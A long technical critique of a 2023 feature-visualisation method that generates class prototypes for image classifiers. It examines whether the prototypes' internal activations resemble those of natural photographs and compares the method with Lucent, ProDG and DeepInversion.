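A weaker form of agreement doesn't require collapse. Fisher's linear discriminant, a classifier from 1936 that Papyan and colleagues relate to their result, has weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_c - \mu_G)$ when all classes share the covariance $\Sigma$. Substituting these weights into the formula for $a^*$ cancels $\Sigma$. The prototype therefore moves away from the global mean along the line through the class mean, exaggerating what distinguishes the average goldfish from the average image.

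It is less certain how much of this applies to the networks that people visualise. On ImageNet, Papyan and colleagues marked the start of the late phase at 99.6% training accuracy. They trained on 600 images per class, without the usual random alterations to training images (augmentation). *Unpacking Softmax* (2025) points out that strong augmentation often prevents networks from reaching this phase. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) looked for collapse in an image network and a language network, on two datasets each, and found no strong evidence of it within the standard number of training steps.

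Partial collapse is still possible because collapse happens gradually and begins before the late phase, as *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) explains. But it may not extend to photographs outside the training set. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse did not carry over to test images for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes.

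Collapse is also weaker in layers farther from the output. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) cites earlier work that found a weaker form in intermediate layers, and according to *Unpacking Softmax*, collapse typically increases with depth, although not uniformly in every design. Collapse therefore offers little help in the early and middle layers, where Geirhos and colleagues found the mismatch was greatest.

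### Near the mean is not the same as typical

Tagade and Rumbelow's verbal definition requires activations close to the distribution of natural inputs, but their formal conditions measure closeness to the mean of that distribution. These two kinds of closeness can be very different in a layer with many units.

Take 512 units, the size of the last hidden layer in ResNet-18, and suppose that each varies independently across photographs of the class, following a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1. The average absolute deviation of one unit is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80. A typical photograph therefore lies at an L1 distance of

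$$512 \times \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 409$$

from the mean. Because unusually large and small deviations largely cancel out over so many units, the standard deviation of this total is only about 14. Almost every photograph lies between 370 and 450. An input at a distance of 200 passes the condition easily, yet it is in a region where there are practically no photographs. The closest of a million would still be more than 300 away.

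This result assumes that the units are independent, which they aren't in a real network. If all 512 rose and fell together, about 30% of photographs would lie within 200 of the mean. Real layers are somewhere between these extremes, so the size of the gap depends on the number of independent ways in which the class varies. Researchers can measure the gap by plotting each photograph's distance from the mean and seeing where the prototype falls.

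Comparing the prototype with individual photographs would have the same problem. In the independent case, two photographs are about 578 apart, while an input exactly at the mean is about 409 from either of them. A prototype can therefore score better than any real image because averaging has removed the individual variation, so a better score is not evidence that the prototype is realistic.

The mean is a reasonable target because Tagade and Rumbelow want a summary of the class, and a good summary leaves out the peculiarities of each photograph. But a high closeness score does not mean that the network processes the prototype as it would process a photograph. Later layers were trained on inputs with natural variation, so an input without it may be as unlike their training inputs as one with too much.

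A more direct test of typicality would check whether an input's activations are about as far from the class mean as those of natural images. This would still not be enough, because the activations can be the right distance from the mean but in a direction where no natural image's activations lie. Some later methods match the whole distribution of activations instead of a single average.

### Classes with several appearances

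A mean is an even worse guide to a class whose images fall into separate groups. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) give examples from ImageNet in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*. The grocery store class includes photographs of rows of fruit, scenes with a cashier and shopfronts seen from a car park. The movie theatre class includes both rows of seats and façades at night. Bell peppers are green, red or yellow, whole or cut open.

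Suppose one unit responds to rows of fruit and another to shopfronts, and that half of the photographs of grocery stores produce activations of (6, 0) and the other half (0, 6). The class mean is (3, 3), and every photograph is at an L1 distance of 6 from it. An image that combines fruit and a shopfront, each activating its unit at half strength, has a distance of 0. A blank image that activates neither unit has a distance of 6, the same as the photographs, so it also satisfies the L1 condition at this layer.

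Something similar can happen when the same object appears in different positions, because convolutional layers have separate activations for each position. If a goldfish is equally likely to be in any of four positions and produces an activation of 8 wherever it is, the mean is (2, 2, 2, 2). A single goldfish gives (8, 0, 0, 0), which is a distance of 12 from the mean. Faint fragments of goldfish that produce an activation of 2 in each position match the mean exactly. Matching the mean therefore favours scattered repetition, though less so when most photographs have their main object near the middle.

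Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune handled variety within a class by making a separate image for each appearance, or facet. For each class, they passed about 1,300 training photographs through a variant of AlexNet and recorded the 4,096 activations of a late layer. They compressed these vectors to two dimensions, divided the points into ten clusters, and averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster. They then ran gradient ascent from each average image. For the bell pepper class, this produced separate images of red, yellow and green peppers, whereas earlier methods had tended to mix colours and parts from different facets in one image.

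Some of their results also point to a complication with the set $\mathbb{I}$, which contains the images that the model assigns to the class, whatever their labels. Several images made for the "grocery store" logit scored higher for a fruit, such as "custard apple" or "fig", than for "grocery store". If the classifier does the same with real photographs of fruit displays, $\mathbb{I}$ excludes those photographs, and the average for grocery stores shifts towards cashiers and shopfronts. The mean could then miss an important appearance of the class because the model assigns those images to another class.

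Neural collapse draws all the appearances of a class together near the output, but they can remain distinct in the last layer even when the distances between them are tiny. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five and trained a network on the merged labels until the activations appeared to have collapsed. They could still reconstruct the original ten classes by clustering the small variation that remained. Clustering the activations is therefore a practical way to look for distinct appearances before trusting a single mean.

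If there are clusters, it is natural to compute a mean for each and apply the two conditions within it. Montavon and colleagues also accept that no single prototype can fully represent a class with several peaks in its distribution. But someone has to choose the number of clusters, and Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune simply used ten for each class. Too few clusters leave different appearances mixed in the means, while too many shrink each cluster towards a single photograph, whose incidental details then remain in the mean. Montavon and colleagues describe an extreme form of this problem, in which a penalty ties the prototype to one reference image. As the penalty grows, the prototype becomes a copy of the reference and no longer provides information about the class.

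## Generating a prototype step by step

Tagade and Rumbelow's algorithm can't turn a prototype into a copy of a reference photograph, because no photograph enters the optimisation. It is gradient ascent on a class logit, as in Lucent, the PyTorch version of Olah's methods. It differs from Lucent in the starting image, the coordinates the optimiser adjusts, the size of the random transformations and the loss. For a class $c$, it runs roughly like this:

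```
x = random values between 0 and 1, shape 3 × 224 × 224

repeat until all classes are about equally likely:
    p = softmax(model(normalise(x)))
    change x to reduce the variance of p

repeat 512 times:
    t = a random scaling, rotation and shift
    S = model(t(normalise(x)))
    loss = -S[c] + weight * roughness(x)
    change x with Adam (learning rate 0.05) to reduce loss
```

### A start that favours no class

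The random pixels look like coloured static, but a classifier may still give one patch of static a high score for "jellyfish" and another for "doormat". Ascent towards "goldfish" would then start from an image that already contains evidence for another class, and some of that evidence could remain in the finished picture. Tagade and Rumbelow therefore first minimise what they call the probability variance loss, until the classifier gives every class roughly the same probability.

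They give no formula for it. The name suggests the variance of the softmax probabilities over the $C$ classes:

$$L_{pv} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_k \left(p_k - \frac{1}{C}\right)^2$$

With 1,000 classes, this is zero when every class has a probability of 0.1%, and about 0.001 when one class has all the probability.

Equal probabilities require equal logits, which puts 999 conditions on 150,528 pixel values. A vast number of images satisfy these conditions, so different starting noise leads to different balanced images, with different activations in the network's middle layers. In its launch announcement, Leap Labs wrote that interpretability algorithms should produce consistent outputs whatever the random initialisation. Balancing the logits removes the initial preference for particular classes but not the other effects of the starting noise. It may also add noise, since tiny coordinated changes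 to many pixels are an easy way to equalise logits.

Tagade and Rumbelow don't report how many steps this stage takes, whether the random transformations apply during it, or how prototypes turn out without it. Lucent has no equivalent stage. By default, it starts from faint noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 and passes the result through a sigmoid, which keeps every value between 0 and 1, so the starting image is close to plain grey. Some classes will still have higher logits than others, but the starting image varies much less from run to run.

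### Normalisation and large transformations

The next step is to preprocess the image in the same way as the model's training images. For ImageNet models, this means subtracting the training set's mean from each colour channel and dividing by that channel's standard deviation. With the usual PyTorch values, a red value of 0.5 becomes (0.5 − 0.485)/0.229, or about 0.07. Without this step, the network would receive inputs with a brightness and contrast that did not occur in training, and the activations would have the wrong magnitudes from the first layer on. Lucent also normalises its images.

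The two programs differ most in their random transformations. Lucent pads the image by 12 pixels, shifts it by up to 8, rescales it by up to 10% either way, rotates it by up to 10 degrees and shifts it again by up to 4. Tagade and Rumbelow scale the image by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3, with a rotation setting of 180 and a translation setting of 0.5. If these settings follow PyTorch's usual convention, the image can rotate to any angle and move by up to half its width and height, or 112 pixels each way.

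Ignoring scaling and rotation, shifts this large keep about 56% of the image in the frame in an average step, and only a quarter in an extreme one. The centre pixel never leaves the frame, while a corner pixel is visible about a quarter of the time.

Because each step draws a new transformation, the ascent approximately maximises an average:

$$\max_x \;\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[S_c(\tau(N(x)))\big] - \lambda\, L_{hf}(x)$$

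Here $N$ is the normalisation, $\tau$ a random transformation, and $L_{hf}$ the penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, with weight $\lambda$. Averaging over $\tau$ favours shapes that the network recognises at many angles, sizes and positions over noise that works under only one transformation.

But the average also suppresses real knowledge that depends on position or orientation. If a classifier uses the fact that the sky is usually at the top, a prototype made with full rotation will hardly show it. In the documentation of leap-ie, its Python package for generating prototypes, Leap Labs suggests turning the transformations off for models trained on images where position matters, such as brain scans. It labels that option very experimental.

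Tagade and Rumbelow also don't specify what fills the empty part of the frame after a shift. Filling it with zeros makes it black if done before normalisation, or ImageNet's average colour if done after. On average, 44% of the frame is empty at each step, so the choice could affect which colours and edges the optimiser adds.

### The loss and the pixel updates

The loss has two terms. The first is the negative of the class logit, so reducing the loss raises the logit. The second, which Tagade and Rumbelow call the high-frequency loss, penalises large differences between adjacent pixels to reduce any fine noise left by the transformations. Tagade and Rumbelow report that Olah and colleagues used only the first term.

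The penalty's exact form is another missing detail. It could add up the absolute differences between neighbours or their squares, and the two favour different pictures. Take a row of four pixels:

| Row of pixels | Sum of absolute differences | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating: 0, 1, 0, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Sharp edge: 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smooth ramp: 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 | 1 | ⅓ |

Both versions discourage the alternating pattern. Absolute differences penalize the edge and the ramp equally, whereas squared differences penalize the ramp only a third as much as the edge and so tend to blur outlines.

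The weight $\lambda$ matters at least as much, and Tagade and Rumbelow don't give its value either. In the leap-ie documentation, Leap Labs recommends a lower weight if the prototype is very blurry and a higher one if it is noisy. Leap Labs also says that the right value depends on the model's architecture and is hard to predict, and advises starting from zero.

Adam then updates the pixels directly, whereas Lucent updates Fourier coordinates. Tagade and Rumbelow write that these coordinates make Lucent's visualisations unrepresentative of natural class features. They may be right, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the coordinates, because Lucent also uses smaller transformations, a different starting image and no high-frequency penalty. They report no run in which only the coordinates change, though such a run would be easy to do because Lucent lets users switch off the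 Fourier coordinates or supply their own transformations.

Updating pixels directly also removes the limit that Lucent's sigmoid places on their values. Adam moves each value by roughly the learning rate at most, so 512 steps of 0.05 could in principle move a pixel 25 times the width of the valid range. Opposing steps cancel much of this movement, and the penalty discourages differences between neighbouring pixels, but a whole region can still drift out of range together. Tagade and Rumbelow don't mention clipping, so it isn't clear whether their optimiser can raise the logit simply by exaggerating contrast.

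The loss doesn't measure internal activations, so a very unnatural image could have a low loss if its logit were high enough and its pixels smooth enough. Any closeness to natural activations has to come from the design of the procedure, and the set of transformations is the only part that Tagade and Rumbelow tuned for closeness.

### The sweep over 125 settings

They chose the transformations by trial on one class, goldfish, and one network, ResNet-18. Each of the three transformations had five options:

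- scaling: none, 0.9–1.1, 0.8–1.2, 0.7–1.3 or 0.5–1.5
- rotation: none, 30, 60, 90 or 180 degrees
- translation: none, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 of the image's size

This gives 125 combinations. They generated a goldfish prototype with each and computed its Spearman similarity to the mean activations of 100 goldfish photographs, averaged over all the layers. The best five were:

| Scale | Rotation | Translation | Average similarity |
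|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7–1.3 | 180 | 0.5 | 0.564 |
| 0.5–1.5 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.563 |
| 0.8–1.2 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.562 |
| 0.5–1.5 | 60 | 0.1 | 0.561 |
| 0.7–1.3 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.560 |

Tagade and Rumbelow used the settings in the top row for their other experiments. That row scores only 0.004 higher than the fifth, and they don't report repeating any setting with a different random start, so a second run could easily produce a different order. The first and last rows differ only in rotation (180 degrees and 30 degrees), and their scores are almost the same. The table is therefore better evidence that several fairly strong combinations work about equally well than that full rotation is best.

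Large shifts look more important, since four of the five reported combinations use the maximum. All five use all three transformations, as do 64 of the 125 combinations. The other 120 scores are missing, including the one for no transformations, so readers can't tell how much of the similarity comes from the transformations and how much an unconstrained goldfish image would have reached anyway. Tagade and Rumbelow show four goldfish pictures with regularisation increasing from none, but readers can only judge these by eye.

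Full rotation may also work better for goldfish than for some other classes, because people photograph goldfish from above and from the side, swimming in all directions. Academic gowns nearly always appear upright, so a smaller angle might have worked better in a sweep on gowns.

The sweep tried only 125 settings, which left little room for exploiting weaknesses in the similarity score. Tagade and Rumbelow later tested the method on 11 classes that don't include goldfish, and they describe no separate sweep for their second network, Inception-V1. Good results in those tests can't come directly from fitting the transformations to the 11 classes.

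### How independent of data the method is

The paper's title includes the phrase "data independent interpretability". The practical claim is that a developer can find out what a model has learned, and where it might fail, even if no test set contains an example of the failure.

Photographs still contribute in three places. The normalisation uses six numbers computed from ImageNet, a mean and a standard deviation for each colour channel. The sweep used 100 goldfish photographs. Checking whether a finished prototype meets the definition requires photographs of its class.

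The first two contributions are small. Choosing one of 125 settings can pass at most about 7 bits of information from the photographs to the method, far too little to describe what a goldfish looks like. The claim holds in the sense that someone who takes the settings as given can generate a prototype for any class of an ImageNet model without any photographs. Whatever appears in the prototype will come from the model, the starting noise and the general preferences built into the procedure.

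The third contribution is a bigger problem for the claim because it concerns natural activations, which are supposed to distinguish prototypes from other visualisations. Without photographs, a user can produce a picture but can't know whether its activations are natural. They have to trust that settings tuned on goldfish in ResNet-18 also suit their own class and model. That is reasonable for another ImageNet classifier but doubtful for a model trained on brain scans, where the user would need new settings and therefore some scans to choose them with. Leap Labs' launch announcement described an engine that takes in a model, ideally along with its training data or a representative part of it.

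So generation needs almost no data, though verification still depends on it. Other methods use data in different ways. Görgün and colleagues draw the reference images for VITAL from the whole ImageNet training set. Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026), in *ProDG*, call their prototypes data-free, but the method relies on a second model trained on images.

ProDG explains the individual channels (feature detectors) of a frozen classifier using pictures from that second model, FLUX.1-schnell, which generates them from text. It first generates pictures from the class names and assigns each channel the name whose pictures isolate it best. It then uses gradient steps to adjust the numerical encoding of that name so that new pictures maximise the channel's "purity", which is its activation at its strongest position divided by the length of the whole activation vector there. ProDG also learns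 a rotation of the channels that separates mixed features, and compensates for the rotation in the final layer so that the classifier's logits don't change.

ProDG requires no photographs, which helps when medical or financial data are confidential. But its pictures also reflect what the generator has learned about how things look. The detail in a convincing picture of a tortoise shell may come from FLUX, and the classifier may respond only to a coarse pattern within it. Tagade and Rumbelow use no second model, so their pictures are cruder but easier to attribute to the classifier.

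### Options in leap-ie

Leap released a version of the method as software at about the same time as the paper. The package takes a PyTorch or TensorFlow image classifier and a list of class names. piwheels' *leap-ie* page dates version 0.0.2 to 8 September 2023, three weeks before Tagade and Rumbelow submitted the paper, and version 0.3.2 to June 2024. The documentation gives defaults for several settings that the paper leaves out, but they change from version to version:

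| Setting | Paper | Version 0.0.2 | Version 0.0.8 | Version 0.3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 | found automatically |
| Steps | 512 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| High-frequency weight | not given | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Balancing stage | yes | off | off | off |
| Starting value | random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Transformations | chosen by sweep | "xl" | "xl" | "xl" |

The defaults of Leap Labs' version 0.0.2 are the closest to the paper, but its high-frequency weight of 1 is only a plausible guess for the missing value. The documentation does not give the angles and distances that "xl" stands for. Version 0.0.8, released three days later, has a learning rate ten times smaller. Its documentation recommends a rate of around 1% of the input range, which would be 0.01 for pixels between 0 and 1, a fifth of the paper's value. Leap Labs' later *leap-ie* documentation describes an automatic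 search for the rate over the first 500 steps. Its main list of options gives the default high-frequency weight as 0, but the option's description further down still gives 1.

All three versions leave the balancing stage off by default. According to the documentation, balancing takes a bit longer but ensures that the initial image doesn't bias the prototypes. With the stage off and a constant starting value of 0, every prototype starts from the same image. This makes runs easier to repeat, but any preference the model has for particular classes on a blank input remains.

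The package also has a useful option that isn't in the paper, an alpha channel, which gives each pixel an adjustable opacity. Pixels that don't affect the prediction can then become transparent. In an ordinary prototype those pixels keep some colour, and a viewer may mistake leftover noise for something the model has learned. The option became the default in version 0.0.8 but was off by default again by version 0.3.2.

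The package also reports "entanglement", meaning the other classes that share features with a prototype, and marks the shared features. Its documentation defines a prototype as an input that maximises the probability of a class. This omits the paper's condition that the activations be close to natural ones, which distinguished its definition from ordinary activation maximisation. The documentation also lists no measure of that closeness.

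### The 2024 variant

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) includes a revised version of the method, which Tagade and Rumbelow entered in the contest to find planted trojans. This version still optimises pixels under random affine transformations and a light high-frequency penalty. But it replaces the logit objective with one based on cosine similarity, and adds a term that encourages the prototypes of a class to differ from one another.

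Tagade and Rumbelow made the first change because maximising the logit tended to hide subtle features, such as trojans, behind the class's stronger natural features. If adding orange scales raises the "goldfish" logit most, the optimiser will keep adding them, even if a small green star would also raise it.

The description doesn't specify which vectors the cosine compares. One natural possibility is the vector of all logits, $S$, and a target vector with 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the rest. The objective would then be

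$$\cos(S, e_c) = \frac{S_c}{\lVert S \rVert_2}$$

where $e_c$ is the target vector. In a classifier with three classes, suppose that a strong natural feature produces logits of 10, 5 and 5, and a trojan trigger produces 4, 0 and 0. Plain logit maximisation prefers the natural feature by 10 to 4. The cosine prefers the trigger by 1 to 0.82, because the trigger affects the target class alone. The cosine also can't exceed 1, so making a strong feature ever stronger eventually brings no further gain.

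If this reading is right, the change has a drawback that maximising the logit was meant to avoid. The score can rise just because the other logits approach zero, with no new evidence for the target. This effect is large in a network with 1,000 classes. If the target logit is 20 and the other 999 logits are each 1 unit from zero, the cosine is about 0.53, and moving those 999 to zero would nearly double it.

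The diversity term is used because separate runs for one class may keep finding the same features. Casper and colleagues don't give its formula, but Lucent has a standard version. For each image in a batch, it measures how strongly each pair of channels in a chosen layer responds together, then penalises the cosine similarity between different images' measurements. ProDG, by Borycki and colleagues, uses a simpler version. It averages each channel over all positions and penalises the similarity of the resulting vectors for two pictures of the same concept. The leap-ie package also has a diversity weight, which is set to 0 by default and labelled experimental.

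The two changes only partly solved the problem. Strong natural features still tended to dominate the pictures, and Tagade and Rumbelow expected reliable results to need larger batches and careful tuning of the diversity weight. They thought this could make the method hard to use for finding trojans at scale.

They defend the overall approach by arguing that it assumes very little about what an image should look like. Stronger assumptions might make the features easier for people to recognise, but could also add sensible-looking details that the model never learned. This argument is fair when the comparison is with methods that use an image generator. It is less convincing when the comparison is with Lucent, because although optimising pixels assumes less than optimising waves, the transformations chosen in 2023 are far stronger than Lucent's.

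Casper and colleagues report no activation similarities for the new prototypes, so it isn't known whether the variant keeps the property the 2023 version was designed for. The diversity term makes the original test harder to pass, because prototypes that show different appearances of a class can't all be close to a single class mean.

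## How close the generated prototypes come to natural activations

Tagade and Rumbelow measured the activations of prototypes made with their 2023 method. They picked 11 ImageNet classes at random, including leatherback turtle, mosquito net and sewing machine, and generated a prototype of each for two networks, ResNet-18 and InceptionV1. They also collected 100 photographs per class and averaged the photographs' activations to approximate the class mean. At every layer, they compared this mean with the activations of the prototype, the class's own photographs and 100 photographs from other classes.

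### The results

These are the averages over the 11 classes:

| | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers where the prototype has a smaller L1 distance from the class mean than the average photograph of the class | 55 of 67 (82%) | 150 of 223 (67%) |
| Layers where it has a higher Spearman similarity to the class mean | 38 of 67 (57%) | 147 of 224 (66%) |
| Mean Spearman similarity, prototypes | 0.54 ± 0.06 | 0.56 ± 0.07 |
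| Mean Spearman similarity, photographs of the same class | 0.50 ± 0.05 | 0.50 ± 0.05 |
| Mean Spearman similarity, photographs of other classes | 0.41 ± 0.06 | 0.40 ± 0.06 |

Geirhos and colleagues introduced a scale on which 0 stands for photographs of different classes and 1 for photographs of the same class. On this scale, these averages correspond to about 1.4 for the ResNet-18 prototypes and 1.6 for the InceptionV1 prototypes.

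In most layers, the prototypes are closer to the class mean in L1 distance than the average photograph is. This is encouraging because visualisations usually produce much larger activations than photographs do, and activations that large throughout the network would put the prototypes far from the mean in most layers. L1 distance was also not used to tune the method.

Tagade and Rumbelow overstate these results in two places. They write that in most layers the prototypes are closer to the mean than any individual photograph, but they compared the prototypes only with the photographs' average. They also write that prototypes have higher path similarity than photographs for all layers of ResNet-18, though the same sentence gives the figure of 38 out of 67. They probably mean that the average similarity over all layers is higher, which the table supports (0.54 versus 0.50).

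### The comparison with Lucent

For three of the 11 classes, Tagade and Rumbelow also show images made with Lucent. The scores are Spearman similarities to the class mean, averaged over the layers of ResNet-18:

| Class | Prototype | Lucent |
|---|---|---|
| Mosquito net | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Alaskan malamute | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Flute | 0.54 | 0.31 |

All three Lucent images score below 0.41, the average for photographs of other classes. In the network's activations, Lucent's malamute image is less similar to the average malamute photograph than a photograph of another class typically is.

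The gaps of 0.23 to 0.31 are the best evidence that the method improves on earlier feature visualisation. They are much larger than the 0.04 gap between prototypes and photographs. Both kinds of generated image are also compared with the same mean, so any advantage that a mean gives to generated images applies to both.

Three examples are still very few, and Tagade and Rumbelow don't explain how they chose them. They also chose their random transformations by the same Spearman similarity that they report as a measure of success, while Lucent ran with untuned transformations. Trying the same 125 settings in Lucent would show how much of the gap comes from tuning.

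Tuning the method on the same measure used to judge its success matters less for the comparison with photographs. This is because the tuning sweep used none of the 11 classes, and the prototypes scored slightly higher on InceptionV1 than on ResNet-18, the network used for tuning.

For InceptionV1, Tagade and Rumbelow reprint the curve from Geirhos and colleagues next to their own and call it the same experiment. But the two experiments share no classes, and only Tagade and Rumbelow's uses class means.

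Geirhos and colleagues also left out photographs that the network misclassified, and Tagade and Rumbelow don't mention doing so. This could matter because InceptionV1 misclassifies about 31% of ImageNet's validation photographs. Those photographs probably have less typical activations, so including them would lower the standard a prototype has to beat.

### Averages, smoothing and layer counts

The formal definition compares a prototype with every photograph, not just the average one. How far the generated prototypes fall short of it depends partly on what the "±" in the results measures, which Tagade and Rumbelow don't say. If it is the standard deviation across photographs, and the photographs' scores follow a Gaussian distribution, about a fifth of the photographs would score higher than the average ResNet-18 prototype, and the best of 100 would be expected to score above 0.6.

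The "±" might instead measure variation between classes. The overlap between 0.54 ± 0.06 and 0.50 ± 0.05 would then matter less, because every prototype could still score 0.04 higher than the photographs of its class. But the whole difference could also come from a few classes. Deciding between these possibilities requires both scores for each class, and the paper gives only prototype scores, for only three classes.

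The similarity curves are hard to read in detail because Tagade and Rumbelow smoothed them over ten layers, or 15% of ResNet-18. If nine neighbouring layers have a normalised score of 1.1 and one has 0.5, their average is 1.04, so the smoothed curve can stay above 1 even where one layer clearly fails. Geirhos and colleagues smoothed their curves over seven of 138 layers, or 5%.

The normalisation can also exaggerate small differences, because a tiny lead in raw similarity is enough for a high score where the averages for same-class and different-class photographs are nearly equal. Tagade and Rumbelow describe the prototypes' scores above 1 in early layers as "super-normal", but they also report that the raw similarities for prototypes and both groups of photographs are close together through most of the network, then diverge heavily near the end. Geirhos and colleagues dropped the layers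 with the smallest gaps between the two photograph averages, but Tagade and Rumbelow mention no such rule.

Counting the layers that a prototype wins avoids dividing by a small gap, but it gives a lead of 0.001 the same weight as a lead of 0.1. It may also count some activations more than once. The totals of 67 and 223 match the numbers of named modules in the two networks as implemented in torchvision, PyTorch's standard image library. Counting InceptionV1 itself as a module gives 224, which would explain why the paper has two totals for that network.

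Some of these modules only group others, and their output is the same as that of the last module inside them. ResNet-18 has 15 such grouping modules, so if Tagade and Rumbelow counted modules, they had at most 52 distinct sets of activations. Even distinct layers aren't independent tests, since each one takes the output of earlier ones as input.

### Why a mean favours generated images

An image without the individual variation of real photographs can come closer to the class mean than any of them. A simple model shows how large this advantage is when closeness is measured by correlation. Suppose that a share $\rho$ of the variance in a photograph's activations is common to its class, and the rest is particular to that photograph. The activations of photograph $i$ in one layer, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, are then

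$$a_i = \sqrt{\rho}\; c + \sqrt{1-\rho}\; e_i$$

where $c$ is the common pattern and $e_i$ comes from the photograph's own background, pose, lighting and so on. Both have variance 1, and the individual patterns are uncorrelated with $c$ and with each other.

Two photographs share only the common pattern, so their correlation is $\rho$. Averaging 100 photographs preserves $c$ and nearly cancels the individual patterns. A photograph's correlation with the mean is therefore about $\sqrt{\rho}$, and an image that produces only the common pattern has a correlation of nearly 1 with the mean. The same-class average of 0.50 in Tagade and Rumbelow's experiment corresponds to $\rho = 0.25$, which gives these values:

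| Input | Correlation with a photograph of the class | Correlation with the class mean |
|---|---|---|
| Another photograph | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| An image with only the common pattern | 0.5 | about 1 |

Real activations don't divide this neatly, and Spearman similarity uses ranks, so the figures are only a guide.

The table shows why the raw 0.54 for prototypes can't be compared with a raw figure from Geirhos and colleagues, who compared pairs of images. In this model, switching from pairs to the mean doubles every correlation. The normalised score stays the same because the two photograph averages also double. An image with only the common pattern scores twice as high as a photograph in both columns, so comparing pairs would not remove its advantage.

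*Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts the ascent from a photograph instead of noise and penalises changes to the activations in an intermediate layer. On average, the resulting images correlated more strongly with photographs of the class than those photographs did with each other, which the paper calls a "super-natural" score.

The correlations for Tagade and Rumbelow's prototypes are far below the maximum of 1. In the model, the square of an image's correlation with the mean is the share of its variance that follows the common pattern. That share is about 29% for the average ResNet-18 prototype, 25% for a photograph and 8% for the three Lucent images. The test doesn't measure what makes up the other 71% of the prototype's variance. It could be leftover noise instead of the natural variation found in a photograph, and the score would be the same.

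The common pattern isn't all specific to the class either. Photographs of other classes have an average similarity of 0.41 to the class mean, so much of the pattern must be common to photographs in general. If we extend the model to include this, about 0.20 of the 0.25 is general and only 0.05 belongs to the class. An image with just the general pattern would have a correlation of

$$\sqrt{0.20 / 0.25} \approx 0.9$$

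with the class mean, although it would contain nothing specific to goldfish or flutes.

A high average similarity is therefore weak evidence that a prototype resembles its own class. More of the similarity is probably class-specific near the output, where the raw similarities diverge, but the ascent on the logit already pushes activations towards the class there.

### A fairer test

Tagade and Rumbelow appear to have used the same 100 photographs to compute the class mean and to compare against it. This slightly favours the photographs over the prototype, because each photograph contributed to the mean. In the model above, it raises a photograph's correlation from 0.49 to 0.51. A fairer test would compute the mean from one set of correctly classified photographs and compare it with the prototype and a second set.

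At each layer, the test should also report how many photographs are closer to the mean than the prototype is. A layer counts as won whether the prototype is closer to the mean than 60 of 100 photographs or all 100, but in the second case the prototype may be unnaturally close to it.

*CoSy* (2024) compares whole distributions of activations, but only at the output. It passed synthetic and natural images of 50 classes through several networks and recorded the activation of each class's output unit. The two distributions overlapped strongly, with a slightly higher median for the synthetic images. A test of prototypes would need the same comparison in the earlier layers, for combinations of units as well as single ones. One could train a small classifier on each layer's activations to tell prototypes from photographs. If it did no better than chance on new examples, that would be good evidence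 that the activations are natural, provided the classifier was powerful enough to find a difference.

Each prototype should also be compared with the means of other classes. A flute prototype that is equally close to the means for flutes, refrigerators and turtles matches only what photographs have in common. Several random starts per class would show how much the scores vary. Newer networks are also worth including, because ResNet-18 and InceptionV1 are small convolutional networks from the mid-2010s, and their results may not carry over to vision transformers.

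As of October 2026, no independent group seems to have published a replication of Tagade and Rumbelow's work, which they presented as a poster at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop. *Feature Accentuation* comes closest to a follow-up because it runs the check by Geirhos and colleagues, but on a different kind of image.

Görgün and colleagues compare VITAL with three other visualisation methods but not with prototypes, and their main experiments don't measure path similarity. Replicating the original test would take little compute, since it needed only 22 prototypes at 512 steps each, but anyone attempting it would have to guess the weight of the high-frequency penalty.

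## Methods that build naturalness into the optimisation

Tagade and Rumbelow's loss has no term that penalises unnatural activations. Their random transformations keep a prototype's activations fairly close to the class mean, but nothing in the optimisation corrects activations that move away from it. Some researchers have since added a term that compares the generated image's activations with those of photographs at every step. Others restrict the image itself instead, with either a simple statistical rule or a second model trained on photographs.

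### Statistics stored inside the classifier

In *Dreaming to Distill*, Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) trained small "student" classifiers to imitate a large "teacher" whose training photographs were unavailable. They generated substitutes from the teacher itself, and wanted these to produce natural activations. Their method, DeepInversion, uses batch normalisation, a kind of layer found in most convolutional networks of the time. During training, this layer rescales each channel's activations to a standard mean and variance, and keeps running averages of the original means and variances. A trained network therefore contains a summary of how strongly the training photographs activated each channel.

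The loss for a batch of generated images $X$ has three parts:

$$L_{\text{class}}(X) + R_{\text{image}}(X) + \alpha \sum_l \Big( \lVert \mu_l(X) - \bar{\mu}_l \rVert_2 + \lVert \sigma_l^2(X) - \bar{\sigma}_l^2 \rVert_2 \Big)$$

The first term is an ordinary classification loss, such as the negative logarithm of the target class's probability. The second penalises large pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels. In the third, $\mu_l(X)$ and $\sigma_l^2(X)$ are the mean and variance of each channel at layer $l$ over the batch, and the bars mark the stored values.

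On CIFAR-10, the third part, the stored statistics, improved accuracy the most. A student trained on images generated with the classification loss alone reached 13.6% accuracy on real photographs, where guessing would give 10%. Adding the image penalties raised this to 30.0%, and adding the stored statistics raised it to 91.4%, compared with 95.4% for the teacher. An extra term that favours images on which teacher and student disagree raised the student's accuracy to 93.3%.

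The method that Yin and colleagues call data-free uses no photographs, but it does use statistics computed from the classifier's training data. The batch-normalisation layers of a ResNet-50 hold 53,120 of these, whereas the 2023 prototype algorithm uses six such statistics.

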